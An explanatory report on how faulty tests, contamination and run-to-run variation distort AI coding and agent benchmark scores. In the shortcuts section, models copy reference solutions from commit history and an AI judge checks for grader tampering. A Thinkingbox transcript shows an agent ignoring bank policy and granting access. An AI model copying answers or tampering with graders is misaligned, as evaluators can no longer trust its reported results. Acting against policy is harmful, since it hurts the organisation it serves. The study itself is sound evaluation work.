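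The corrected count of 113 is 31 more than OpenAI's 82, but the two counts use different thresholds. The judges flagged a task if its tests rejected even one reasonable alternative, and they rated 78 of the 117 flagged tasks as only mildly unfair. OpenAI counted tasks that were close to unsolvable. The correction is also approximate, because the 206 known tasks were clear cases and nobody measured the judges' accuracy on borderline ones.

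The judges mostly flagged tasks that agents struggle to solve, which are the kind OpenAI examined. They flagged 85 per cent of the tasks that none of the 30 highest-scoring agents on the public leaderboard solved, but only 5 per cent of those that at least 90 per cent of the agents solved. The lower figure is barely above the rate at which the judges wrongly flag sound tasks. This suggests that OpenAI missed few badly flawed tasks by setting aside the ones o3 solved reliably, though it doesn't rule out milder faults in the tasks between these extremes.

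On average, the 30 agents solved 31 per cent of the flagged tasks and 88 per cent of the others. The average agent therefore failed about 127 tasks, including about 81 of the 117 flagged ones. The flagged tasks made up less than a quarter of the benchmark but accounted for almost two thirds of the failures.

A low success rate on flagged tasks doesn't prove that the failed solutions were correct, since the judges may have picked out hard tasks. Aggarwal and Hu therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the unfair requirements in the flagged tests, without seeing any agent's solution, and regraded 2,186 solutions that had failed only the tests of the new behaviour. Of these, 61 per cent passed. If all those that passed were correct, each of the 30 agents would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, or up to 12 percentage points.

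That is an upper limit, because looser tests also let wrong solutions through. When the same model had to loosen the tests of 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29 per cent of the failed solutions passed. Most of these came from five tasks, and in four of those the solutions that Aggarwal and Hu inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one. The model was also one of the two judges, so its changes to the flagged tasks' tests partly reflected its own earlier judgements. But when the researchers left out the judges' findings and allowed the model to refuse, it changed no tests for the 79 unflagged tasks, and 49 per cent of the failed solutions on flagged tasks passed. Unfair tests probably account for a large part of the failures on SWE-bench Verified, but the exact share is unknown.

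### SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro, developed by the AI data company Scale AI, has 731 public tasks from 11 software projects. Scale AI tried to prevent unstated requirements by adding to each issue a written list of requirements and a description of the functions the tests would call. OpenAI published its audit in July 2026.

An automated filter first checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed these in two ways. In one review, AI agents with access to each project's code repeatedly ran tests and examined failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced engineers looked at each task, wrote down an opinion before they saw the automated analysis, and sent disagreements for further checks. They judged 249 tasks broken, or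 34.1 per cent. OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30 per cent.

Both counts include tests that check too little, which cause false passes. The engineers judged this the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), and the agent-assisted review did so in 4.1 per cent (about 30). Without these tasks, the engineers' count falls to about 180 and the agent-assisted count to about 170. The two reviews therefore agree closely on how many tasks can fail correct work, and most of their disagreement is about weak tests. Neither review provides much evidence about the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag.

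If 170 tasks rejected all correct work, the ceiling of SWE-Bench Pro would be about 77 per cent. With 180 such tasks, the engineers' count, it would be about 75 per cent. But frontier models had already reached 80.3 per cent when OpenAI published the audit, so the best model must have passed at least 26 of the 170 tasks judged unfair, or 36 of the 180. It may have guessed the missing detail, inferred it from the code, or known the original solution. An audit of this kind counts the tasks on which a correct solution can fail, so its total can differ from the number of points an agent will lose.

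In May 2026, Datacurve published a separate audit of SWE-Bench Pro alongside its own coding benchmark, DeepSWE, so it had a commercial interest in finding SWE-Bench Pro's graders less reliable than its own. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark, ran ten model configurations three times on each task, and had an AI judge decide whether each solution worked. SWE-Bench Pro's graders rejected correct solutions 24 per cent of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5 per cent of the time. For DeepSWE, the figures were 1.1 and 0.3 per cent.

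The 900 attempts on SWE-Bench Pro provide less evidence than their number suggests because they cover only 30 tasks, and a strict test tends to fail many solutions to the same task. If all attempts at a task passed or failed together, the 95 per cent interval around the 24 per cent would run from about 12 to 42. If the tests do fail 24 per cent of correct attempts, the ceiling is 76 per cent, again below the best score. Datacurve's figure is close to OpenAI's count of unfair tasks, which makes it more credible despite the company's interest in the result.

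Datacurve's low figures for DeepSWE need independent checks. *TestJack* (2026), which audits coding benchmarks by generating new tests, judged the instructions for 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks underspecified. That doesn't contradict Datacurve's 1.1 per cent, because a vague instruction causes a false failure only when the grader accepts just one reading of it. In two of the 29 tasks that *TestJack* examined closely, the official tests had passed every attempt.

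Scale AI responded in October 2026 with a revised benchmark, which it produced with the AI company Reflection AI. Dan and colleagues cite OpenAI's 30 per cent estimate without disputing it. They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, so 480 tasks, or 66 per cent, needed some specific change. The 66 per cent is not a false-failure rate, because for 223 of the repaired tasks the engineers changed only the grading files, for example to run fewer unrelated tests, and many of those tasks may have graded most solutions correctly before. In 141 tasks, the tests required something the instruction didn't state, and in 15 the tests and the instruction contradicted each other.

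| Review of SWE-Bench Pro | Tasks examined in detail | Tasks with any fault | Tasks whose tests and instruction don't match |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agent-assisted | 286 | 200 | about 170 |
| OpenAI, engineers | 286 | 249 | about 180 |
| Dan and colleagues | 731 | 480 | 156 |
| Aggarwal and Hu | 731 | not measured | 258 |

Three of the four counts in the last column are close, at 156 to 180 tasks (21 to 25 per cent of the benchmark), although they come from reviewers at two companies with different interests. Aggarwal and Hu's AI judges flagged 258. The judges caught only 78 per cent of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks known to have unfair tests, but their false alarm rate on this benchmark is unknown because no one has a set of its tasks known to be sound. Their higher count is therefore weaker evidence than the human reviews.

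The best evidence that these faults caused failures comes from agents' results before and after a repair. In a task from the security scanner vuls, the agent has to list the applications on a Mac and, if it can't read an application's name, use the name of its folder. Agents reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test required "Sample", because the reference solution drops the ending, a rule missing from the instruction. None of the agents Dan and colleagues had tried solved the task. After engineers added the rule to the instruction and left the tests unchanged, all five systems they tested solved it. Dan and colleagues report 27 tasks with repaired instructions. Every agent had failed 18 of them before the repair, and all the frontier systems now solve 15.

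### Customer service and computer use

Flawed tasks are also common in benchmarks that grade the result of an agent's actions instead of running code tests. Cuadron and colleagues (2025) found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in tau-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations. If the reference database breaks the airline's rules, an agent that follows the rules ends with a different database and fails. If all 24 errors caused correct work to fail, the ceiling would be 52 per cent. The true ceiling is probably higher, because an error in a task need not affect its grade, and some errors may make a task easier. Measuring the net effect on agents' scores requires a rerun on corrected tasks.

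Dong and colleagues examined 150 failed runs of computer-use agents from five benchmarks: OSWorld, WebArena, VisualWebArena, WorkArena and AssistantBench. VisualWebArena's website tasks also require visual evidence, WorkArena uses the business software ServiceNow, and AssistantBench's questions require searching the open web. For each run, reviewers judged whether the agent had really failed, the grader had rejected an acceptable result, or the task was broken.

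| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | Agent's failure | Grader's error | Broken task | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 122 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

The type of fault seems to depend on the type of grading. WebArena's grader compares text, and it rejected correct answers. OSWorld's grader checks the final state of the machine, and it missed valid ways to reach the goal. AssistantBench depends on live websites, so its errors came from broken searches and blocked access. WorkArena's grader looks up specific records and fields in a database, and it produced no wrong verdicts. But with only 24 failures, a rate of one wrong verdict in eight could have gone undetected.

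The overall share of wrong verdicts was 15.3 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 10.4 to 22.0. Differences between reviewers add more uncertainty. Two AI models labelled every run, and two groups of people labelled 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed. On those 104 runs, the share of verdicts that each model or group considered wrong ranged from 7.7 to 20.2 per cent. Without the screenshots of each run, one AI model found 8 grader errors instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10. Audits that rely on text logs alone may therefore underestimate how often graders are wrong.

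Of the 150 failures, 122 were real failures by the agents. In 36 of these, the agent repeated an action that had no effect. In one WorkArena run, it clicked the same "ALL RESULTS" button 27 times while the screen stayed the same. If better agents halved the number of real failures and nothing else changed, the share of wrong verdicts among the failures would rise from 15 to about 26 per cent.

Developers can easily mistake a faulty grader for a weak agent. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) lists 28 grader defects that its researchers found while building a set of tasks in which agents revive old software. Of these, 24 caused correct work to fail and two let wrong work pass. In 27 of the 28 cases, the researchers had first blamed the model.

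## Tasks that pass wrong or unearned work

False passes are less likely to be noticed than false failures, because developers have little reason to complain unless their agent did the work and lost the point.

Suppose an agent scores 97 on a benchmark of 100 tasks, but two of its three recorded failures are false and two of its 97 passes are wrong. The agent really failed three tasks, so the score happens to be right. But an engineer who reads only the three recorded failures will find one real mistake and two grading errors, miss the two wrong passes, and conclude that the agent succeeds 99 per cent of the time. A company that gives the agent 1,000 jobs a week would then expect 10 failures and get 30.

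An audit that covers only failures can raise a score but cannot lower it, because every error it finds turns a fail into a pass. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified left out the tasks that o3 solved reliably, and those would include any task whose tests accept almost any change. Dong and colleagues' review of computer-use agents also covered only failed runs.

### Weak tests

A test suite is weak if it accepts solutions that don't do what the instruction asks. Weak tests, like strict ones, are common in tasks taken from GitHub because the developer only had to confirm one fix. One SWE-bench task concerns PolyFit, a function in the Python charting library seaborn that fits a curve to a set of points. The function has to handle missing data, but the original test covers only the case in which both the x and the y values have gaps. IBM's agent wrote a fix that removes the gaps from each list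 separately and stops with an error if the lists then differ in length. The fix passes the test, but the function still fails when only one list has a gap.

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks with insufficient tests by having GPT-4o write extra ones. GPT-4o first picked the files, functions and lines where the new tests belonged. The researchers then ran the new tests on the reference solution and on the agents' changes that had passed the original tests. Whenever a change behaved differently from the reference solution, two of the researchers read the code and decided whether the original tests were insufficient.

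They found 26 tasks with weak tests in SWE-bench Verified. Agents had submitted 584 changes that passed the original tests for these tasks, and 92 of them (15.7 per cent) failed the new tests. In SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task selection from the original SWE-bench, 170 of 599 (28.4 per cent) failed. These percentages cover only tasks with weak tests, so they are not false-pass rates for either benchmark as a whole.

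The software that reads the test results caused other false passes. It misread the names of many tests, for example when a log entry ran over two lines, so the list of tests that an agent had to pass was wrong for 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Correcting this exposed 79 false passes. After both corrections, 11 of the 45 agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard changed rank, as did 18 of the 44 on SWE-bench Lite. The scores moved little. Amazon's agent, which had led SWE-bench Verified, fell from 55.0 to 53.6 per cent and tied with the runner-up, devlo, which had scored 54.2.

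In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write tests for relevant code that the original tests never ran. The model then wrote plausible but wrong fixes that passed the tests, and added tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8 per cent) of the 11,041 changes that the original tests had accepted from the top 30 agents, while UTBoost's tests rejected 105. The agents' scores fell by 14.6 percentage points on average. The leader's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent, which moved it from first place to fifth.

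Stricter tests can also reject correct work. When the researchers checked all 500 tasks by hand, they found that the new tests for 53 of them required details specific to the reference solution, and they rewrote those tests. Leaving these tasks out lowers the number of rejected changes to 1,683, or 15.2 per cent. The paper's main example, a Django task that involves finding a new way to pass a database password to another program, is also debatable. The reference solution first converts the password to text, and 25 changes that skip this step fail a new test that uses a password of another type. A careful developer might well add the conversion, but the task, as the paper summarises it, doesn't mention one. Two of the researchers also examined 100 rejected changes and attributed 47 of the rejections to wrong logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. This suggests that most rejections were deserved,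 although the researchers had no category for changes that were correct.

The average loss of 14.6 points is close to the gain of up to 12 points that Aggarwal and Hu estimated for leading agents on the same benchmark after loosening its unfair tests. Both figures are probably too high, but they suggest that false passes and false failures are similarly common on SWE-bench Verified, so a leading agent's score may be roughly right even though many individual verdicts are wrong.

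OpenAI's two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro reported weak tests in 9.4 and 4.1 per cent of the tasks. They may have missed some, because the filter that selected tasks for review relied partly on failed attempts, and a task that every agent passes has none. When Yu and colleagues applied the SWE-ABS method to 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that at least one agent had passed, scores fell by 16.5 points on average. They fell by about as much on SWE-bench Verified, where the best agent had originally scored 33 points higher, so harder tasks don't seem to have better tests.

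The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an audit of 100 random tasks, done with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. One task, from the forum software NodeBB, is to let users register with an invitation token but no email address. Both tests supply an email address, so an agent could pass without adding the feature.

### What maintainers would accept

A software project's maintainers can judge a change more fully than its tests can. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares maintainers' judgments of pull requests (PRs) with test results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recruited four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 changes that five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, had written for 95 tasks.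 The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted it or asked for revisions, and gave a main reason for each rejection: it didn't solve the problem, broke other code, or had poor code quality.

Maintainers don't always agree with each other, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human changes, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by this figure, so a model with 34 per cent of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50 per cent. The adjusted scores were still 24 points below the automated ones on average, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap is 35 points.

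Some of this gap is not strictly due to false passes, because a change with clumsy code may still do everything the instruction asked. The news site The Decoder reported that many of the rejections were for functional errors. METR found that the mix of reasons varied by model. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, many attempts moved from failing the tests to passing them with poor code quality. The difference matters for unattended work, where clumsy code can run for years but a change that breaks something else causes damage at once.

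METR also cautions that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after review. The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automated checks, and the newest model was from 2025. METR doesn't claim that agents can't write acceptable changes, and thinks better prompting might fix many of the problems.

The maintainers in the study also checked for false failures by reviewing 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks. They found one task on which the tests had rejected a valid change. That is 3.7 per cent of tasks, with a 95 per cent interval of about 0.1 to 19 per cent. The models were weaker than those that later reached the top of the benchmark, so a larger share of their failures was probably real.

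### Contamination

Correct work is unearned if the agent had already seen the answer in training. SWE-bench takes its tasks from public projects, so a model's training data may include the fix, the tests and the discussion around them. OpenAI checked for this by having GPT-5 question three models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each SWE-bench Verified task, GPT-5 received the ID, description, reference solution and tests. It then had 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorized, and could change its approach after each answer. After each turn, a judge model rated how much task-specific information the answer revealed. In the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the details itself.

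All three models reproduced the reference solution or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function behind a fix in the astronomy library Astropy and quoted the comment above the changed lines word for word. Gemini 3 Flash recited a Django task's description and fix, including the line numbers, from little more than its ID. OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks that each model remembered. A model that recalls a task under persistent questioning may not use that memory when it works on the task.

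The 31 almost impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved are better evidence that memory affects scores. In one of them, the hidden tests require a new Django setting called edit_only, which the instruction doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django may have added this setting around version 4.1 or 4.2, and concluded that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. An expert who knows Django's release notes might do the same today. But the developer who first worked on the issue could not have, because the notes didn't exist yet, and an agent doing new work has no such notes to draw on either.

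*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much contamination raises scores. The method checks whether a model can complete rare snippets from a project, which suggests that the project was in its training data. It also checks whether the fix was still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff. On three open models with known training data, it flagged fewer than 10 per cent of clean tasks as contaminated. Among the SWE-bench Verified tasks rated at one to four hours of work, removing the flagged tasks lowered the success rates of the top ten submissions by more than a fifth.

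The effect shrank from 40 per cent in 2023 to 5 per cent in 2025. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that newer models generalise better, which is plausible because a model that can solve a task anyway gains little from remembering it. But a relative drop of 5 per cent still takes four points off a score of 80, and removing tasks may also make the remaining mix harder.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that contamination persists. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compares two generations of Kimi, a family of models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on Terminal-Bench 4.0. An AI judge looked for cases where a model stated a hidden test rule that was neither in the instruction nor in anything the model had read during the task. It found likely cases on 9 of 63 tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro and on one for its predecessor. One of the tasks asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach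 chorale. When the researchers had the model list its instructions, it included ranges for all four voices, which appear only in the hidden tests. However, voice ranges are textbook knowledge, so the model may have known them without having seen the tests. Schaeffer and Räuker, whose study the paper repeats, found stronger evidence. When they edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, the model they tested kept following the old rule.

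The same paper reports a rerun of a test with 89 DeepSWE tasks that other researchers had altered by changing the requirements or the starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8 to 68.0 per cent, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 75.8 to 62.5. The altered tasks may be harder, so these drops are upper estimates of how much familiarity with the originals raised the scores.

Some developers now try to correct for contamination. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that Anthropic screened three SWE-bench variants for signs of memorised tasks and left the flagged ones out of Claude Opus 4.7's headline scores. Such screening does not fix weak tests, and *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that a task can have either problem without the other. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), for example, presented its benchmark as resistant to contamination, and OpenAI's probe found fewer and milder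 cases there, with no model reproducing a complete fix. But the benchmark's tests were about as weak as those of SWE-bench Verified.

### Shortcuts

An agent can also find the answer while it works, if the test environment contains the official solution or the agent can fetch it from the internet. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, removed SWE-Bench Pro from its index of coding agents in June 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had copied the correct solution from a project's commit history, the record of its past changes. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* confirms the date of the removal but gives no reason.

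After the switch to DeepSWE, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. These changes don't show how much copying had inflated the other agents' scores, because DeepSWE also had different tasks, and Codex may be better at them.

Artificial Analysis now checks passes as well as failures. On Terminal-Bench, an AI judge reads the full record of every passing attempt, and the attempt scores zero if the agent obtained the reference solution or tampered with the grading. An agent that looks for the solution, doesn't find it and then solves the task keeps its pass. This review can catch errors that an audit of failures would miss. It is probably better at finding copied answers than remembered ones, since a model that writes a fix from memory may leave no sign of the source in the record.

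### Scores above the ceiling

If honest, correct work can score at most 75 per cent on a benchmark, an agent that scores 80 must have gained some points another way. A score above the ceiling is therefore a sign of inflation, provided the estimate of the ceiling is right.

At the time of OpenAI's audit, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was almost three points below the estimated ceiling. But a score below the ceiling is not evidence that the passes were earned, because an agent can collect many unearned passes, as GPT-5.2 may have done on the nearly impossible tasks, and still fail enough of the sound tasks to stay below the ceiling.

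The best score on SWE-Bench Pro, 80.3 per cent, is about three points above the ceiling implied by the roughly 170 tasks with unfair tests, which seems to be a sign that some passes were wrong or unearned. Some of the benchmark's broken tasks are too lenient, and correct solutions pass them too, so OpenAI's estimate that 30 per cent of the tasks are broken does not imply a ceiling of 70 per cent.

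The best model solved about 587 of the 731 tasks. The number of the 170 unfair tasks it must have passed depends on how many of the other 561 it solved.

| Success on the other 561 tasks | Unfair tasks it must have passed | Share of the 170 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 26 | 15% |
| 95% | 54 | 32% |
| 90% | 82 | 48% |

An agent can pass a third of the unfair tasks without contamination or copying. On SWE-bench Verified, the 30 leading agents solved 31 per cent of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged as unfair, and some of those passes were probably good guesses or inferences from the surrounding code. Passing nearly half of the unfair tasks would be harder to explain that way. Without the model's results on each task, nobody can tell which row of the table applies.

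The ceiling can also move when evaluators change their set-up. According to Epoch AI's change log for *SWE-bench Verified*, scores improved significantly in February 2026, after the research institute upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits (caps on how much text a model can process). Some false failures come from the test environment, so a ceiling estimated with one set-up may be too low for another.

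Individual tasks give clearer evidence of unearned passes than the total score does, especially when their tests require a detail that nobody could reasonably guess. For example, the hidden test for the vuls task in SWE-Bench Pro required an application's name without its ending. Passing the original version of that task would be much stronger evidence of a remembered or copied answer than a total a few points above an estimated ceiling.

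## What repeated runs can and cannot separate

Evaluators can run every task several times to see which tasks an agent always passes, never passes or passes only sometimes. This takes more computing time but no new tasks or reviewers. Repeated runs show how consistently an agent passes or fails each task, but they rarely show whether the agent or the benchmark is responsible for a failure.

### pass^k and pass@k

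If an agent has a fixed probability ρ of passing a task and its attempts are independent, it passes all k attempts with probability ρ^k, called pass^k, and at least one with probability 1 − (1 − ρ)^k, called pass@k. When k is 1, both equal the ordinary success rate, pass@1. An agent with a 90 per cent success rate on a task has a pass^8 of 43 per cent and a pass@8 of almost exactly 100 per cent.

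A programmer who asks for five versions of a change and keeps the best one benefits from a high pass@5. A shop whose agent prepares the monthly sales report unsupervised needs a high pass^12, because nobody discards the bad attempts.

Evaluators have to estimate both numbers, since they don't know ρ. If the agent succeeds in c of n runs, the standard estimates are

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

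where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. The pass^k estimate is the share of all such picks that contain only successes. If an agent passes 19 of 20 runs, 60 per cent of the possible groups of eight leave out the one failure, so the estimated pass^8 is 60 per cent.

A simpler method is to raise the observed rate to the power k, which gives 66 per cent here. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain why this plug-in estimate is too high on average. A lucky c/n raises the estimate by more than an equally unlucky one lowers it. The standard estimate does not have this bias, but it is zero whenever c is less than k. With 20 runs and k = 20, a task passed 19 times gets the same estimate as one the agent never passed.

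### A worked example with impossible tasks

An agent that succeeds 99 per cent of the time on every sound task has a pass^8 of 0.99^8, or 92.3 per cent, on those tasks. If 5 per cent of a benchmark's tasks are impossible, the agent's measured pass^8 falls to 87.7 per cent. The table compares this agent with one that has the same average score but is equally likely to fail on every task.

| Agent | pass@1 | pass^8 | pass@8 |
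|---|---|---|---|
| 99% on 95 tasks, 0% on five impossible ones | 94.05% | 87.7% | 95.0% |
| 94.05% on each of 100 tasks | 94.05% | 61.2% | 100.0% |

Eight runs per task clearly separate these agents, which a single run could not do. Evaluators have to compute pass^k for each task and then average the results, because raising the benchmark's average score to the eighth power would give the first agent 61.2 per cent as well.

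The same thing happens with real agents. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites GPT-4o's results on the retail tasks of tau-bench, the benchmark that introduced pass^k. The model passed 61 per cent of single attempts and had a pass^8 of 25 per cent. Its pass^8 would have been about 2 per cent if it had been equally likely to pass every task, so its successes were concentrated on certain tasks.

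Repeated runs can't show why the first agent in the table fails its five tasks, because the eight runs would look the same whether no correct solution could pass the tasks or the tasks are sound and the agent lacks a skill they need. In the first case, a company that gives the agent 1,000 jobs a week can expect about 10 failures. In the second, it can expect about 60 if its jobs are like those in the benchmark.

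### What each pattern can hide

For each task, the evaluator observes one pass rate. In the notation used earlier for grading errors, that rate is

ρ(1 − a) + (1 − ρ)b

where ρ is now the agent's true success rate on that task, and a and b are the grader's false-failure and false-pass rates. More runs measure the total more precisely, but they can't divide it into its three parts.

An agent that passes every run may have mastered the task, or it may be making the same mistake every time that a weak test doesn't catch. The agent that made the shop's report print zero after any error would pass all eight runs. So would an agent that had memorized the reference solution from its training data.

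If an agent fails a task on every run, the task may be impossible, the tests may require an unstated detail that the agent never thinks of, or the agent may lack a necessary skill. In the vuls task from SWE-Bench Pro, the cause was an unstated detail.

Tasks that an agent passes only sometimes are the easiest to misread, because the inconsistency looks like the agent's fault. In the pylint task, for example, a change passes only if its helper function is called get_annotation. An agent that writes a correct change in all 20 runs but happens to choose that name in six has a pass rate of 30 per cent, the same as an agent that gets the task right 30 per cent of the time. Results can also vary because test machines are slow, a simulated user words an answer differently, or AI judges change their verdict on identical work.

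Small numbers of runs also put tasks in the wrong group. An agent that passes a task 80 per cent of the time will pass all of its first eight runs about one time in six. One that passes 10 per cent of the time will fail all of its first 20 runs about one time in eight. Milletarì and Kundu point out that the usual estimate of the standard error is zero in both cases, which makes the result look certain when it isn't.

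### Thinkingbox

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduced the largest recent test of this kind, Thinkingbox, which has 507 office tasks at five fictional companies: a shop, a hotel chain, a car insurer, a bank and a consultancy. The agent talks to a simulated customer or employee, looks up records, follows the company's written policy and changes the database. A program compares the final database with the one correct end state recorded for the task and counts any wrong, missing or extra change as a failure. For 30 tasks, an AI judge also checks the agent's last message. Each model attempted every task 20 times.

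| Model | pass@1 | Published pass^20 | Tasks passed 20 of 20 times | Tasks passed 1 to 19 times | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 30.6% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 22.0% | 82 | 358 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 25.4% | 102 | 347 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

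The counts are safer to compare than the published pass^20 figures. Li and colleagues say they used the plug-in estimate, which gives partial credit to tasks passed 19 times, but their figure for Claude Opus 5 is exactly 241 divided by 507, the standard estimate. The standard estimate for GPT-5.4 would be 25.2 per cent instead of the published 30.6.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 are statistically tied on pass@1, but the number of tasks Opus 5 passed in every run is nearly twice GPT-5.4's. GPT-6 Astra is fifth on pass@1 but almost level with Opus 5 on tasks passed in every run. Tasks that the model never passed account for about 62 per cent of Opus 5's failed attempts and 70 per cent of Astra's, but 14 per cent of Kimi K3's, so a company could plan around Astra's failures much more easily than around Kimi K3's.

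Comparing models also limits how many of these tasks can be broken. Kimi K3 never passed 31 tasks, so it passed at least 75 of the 106 that Opus 5 never passed and at least 116 of the 147 that Astra never passed. The grader must accept some solution to those tasks. At most 31 of the 507 tasks (6 per cent) can therefore be impossible for every agent, and fewer if any other model passed some of the 31.

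That doesn't prove that Opus 5 and Astra were wrong on the other tasks. The recorded end state could be wrong, and an agent that sometimes makes the same mistake would sometimes pass. The company's policy might also allow two readings. An agent that always picks the one the benchmark's creators didn't choose fails all 20 runs, while a less consistent agent passes some. Li and colleagues checked every task by hand and revised or removed those where the policy supported conflicting outcomes. Such reviews have missed many faults in other benchmarks, though, and only reading the transcripts could show how often that happened here.

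Some failures are clearly the agent's own. In one transcript, a bank employee with read-only access to an internal program asks for permission to make changes. The agent looks up the policy, which requires treating an upgrade as a new access request. It instead calls the tool that grants access, gets an error because the employee already has access, and then tells him that he qualifies.

Part of the variation between runs comes from the simulated user, a small language model that words its replies differently each time. Li and colleagues had two AI models check 19,390 of its replies for invented or contradictory claims, and the models flagged 6.3 per cent. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of the flagged replies, so the true rate is probably lower. The simulator's mistakes can't be the main cause of inconsistency, because Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, passed 415 of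 the 507 tasks on some runs and failed them on others, even though the checkers flagged only 2 per cent of the simulator's replies to it.

API errors and other system errors also counted as failures, but they can't account for many of them. Among 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models, 85 per cent ended normally, with a final message and a signal that the job was done. In 81 per cent, the agent had also used a tool that changes records. A manager who saw only the agent's final message would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

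Errors may also go undetected in the always-passed tasks. For 477 of the 507 tasks, the program checks only the database, so an agent that makes the right change but describes it wrongly to the customer still passes.

Training gives another clue about the tasks in the middle group. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on separate tasks in the same environment, and its pass@1 rose from 51.7 to 60.8 per cent. Milletarì and Kundu found that its pass@5 and pass@20 did not change significantly. The trained model was more consistent on tasks it could already sometimes solve, but it solved few new ones. This suggests that many of the earlier failures were avoidable. However, the training used the same kind of grader as the test, so it is unclear whether the model learned to work more carefully or learned which details the graders check for.

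### Changing one condition at a time

To find the cause of inconsistent results, evaluators can change one thing and run the tasks again. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) did this on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. Its agent with GPT-5 passed about 78 per cent of the tasks at least once in ten runs and about 36 per cent in all ten. It therefore passed about 42 per cent in some runs but not others, and failed about 22 per cent in every run.

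One possible cause is the randomness with which language models choose each word. When the researchers removed it for three smaller models, pass^3 rose from 12.5 to 18.0 per cent for OpenCUA and from 15.2 to 20.5 for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2 to 16.6 for a Qwen model. For all three, pass^3 remained well below pass@1. The remaining differences between runs presumably came from the test computers, for example from a window that had not finished loading when the agent looked at the screen.

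Another experiment made only cosmetic changes to the environment. Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 fell from 61.2 to 55.7 per cent, and 20 more tasks lost a perfect record than gained one. GPT-5's pass^3 fell from 45.4 to 41.6 per cent, which could be chance, and Kimi 2.5's hardly changed. Claude's drop reflects a real weakness, because a company's computers won't look the same every day.

GPT-5, Claude and Kimi all did better when Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote each task's instructions to state what the grading script would check, while trying not to give away the solution. GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 45.4 to 57.6 per cent, Claude's from 61.2 to 67.3 and Kimi's from 35.7 to 38.2. For GPT-5 and Claude, one attempt with the clearer instructions did about as well as up to five retries in which the agent learned only that it had failed. For Kimi, those retries worked better, raising pass^3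 to 49.6 per cent. The largest gains came from retries in which a simulated user also used the grading results to explain what had gone wrong. With that feedback, pass^3 reached 63.2 per cent for GPT-5, 70.6 for Claude and 63.4 for Kimi, although part of the gain comes from the extra attempts alone.

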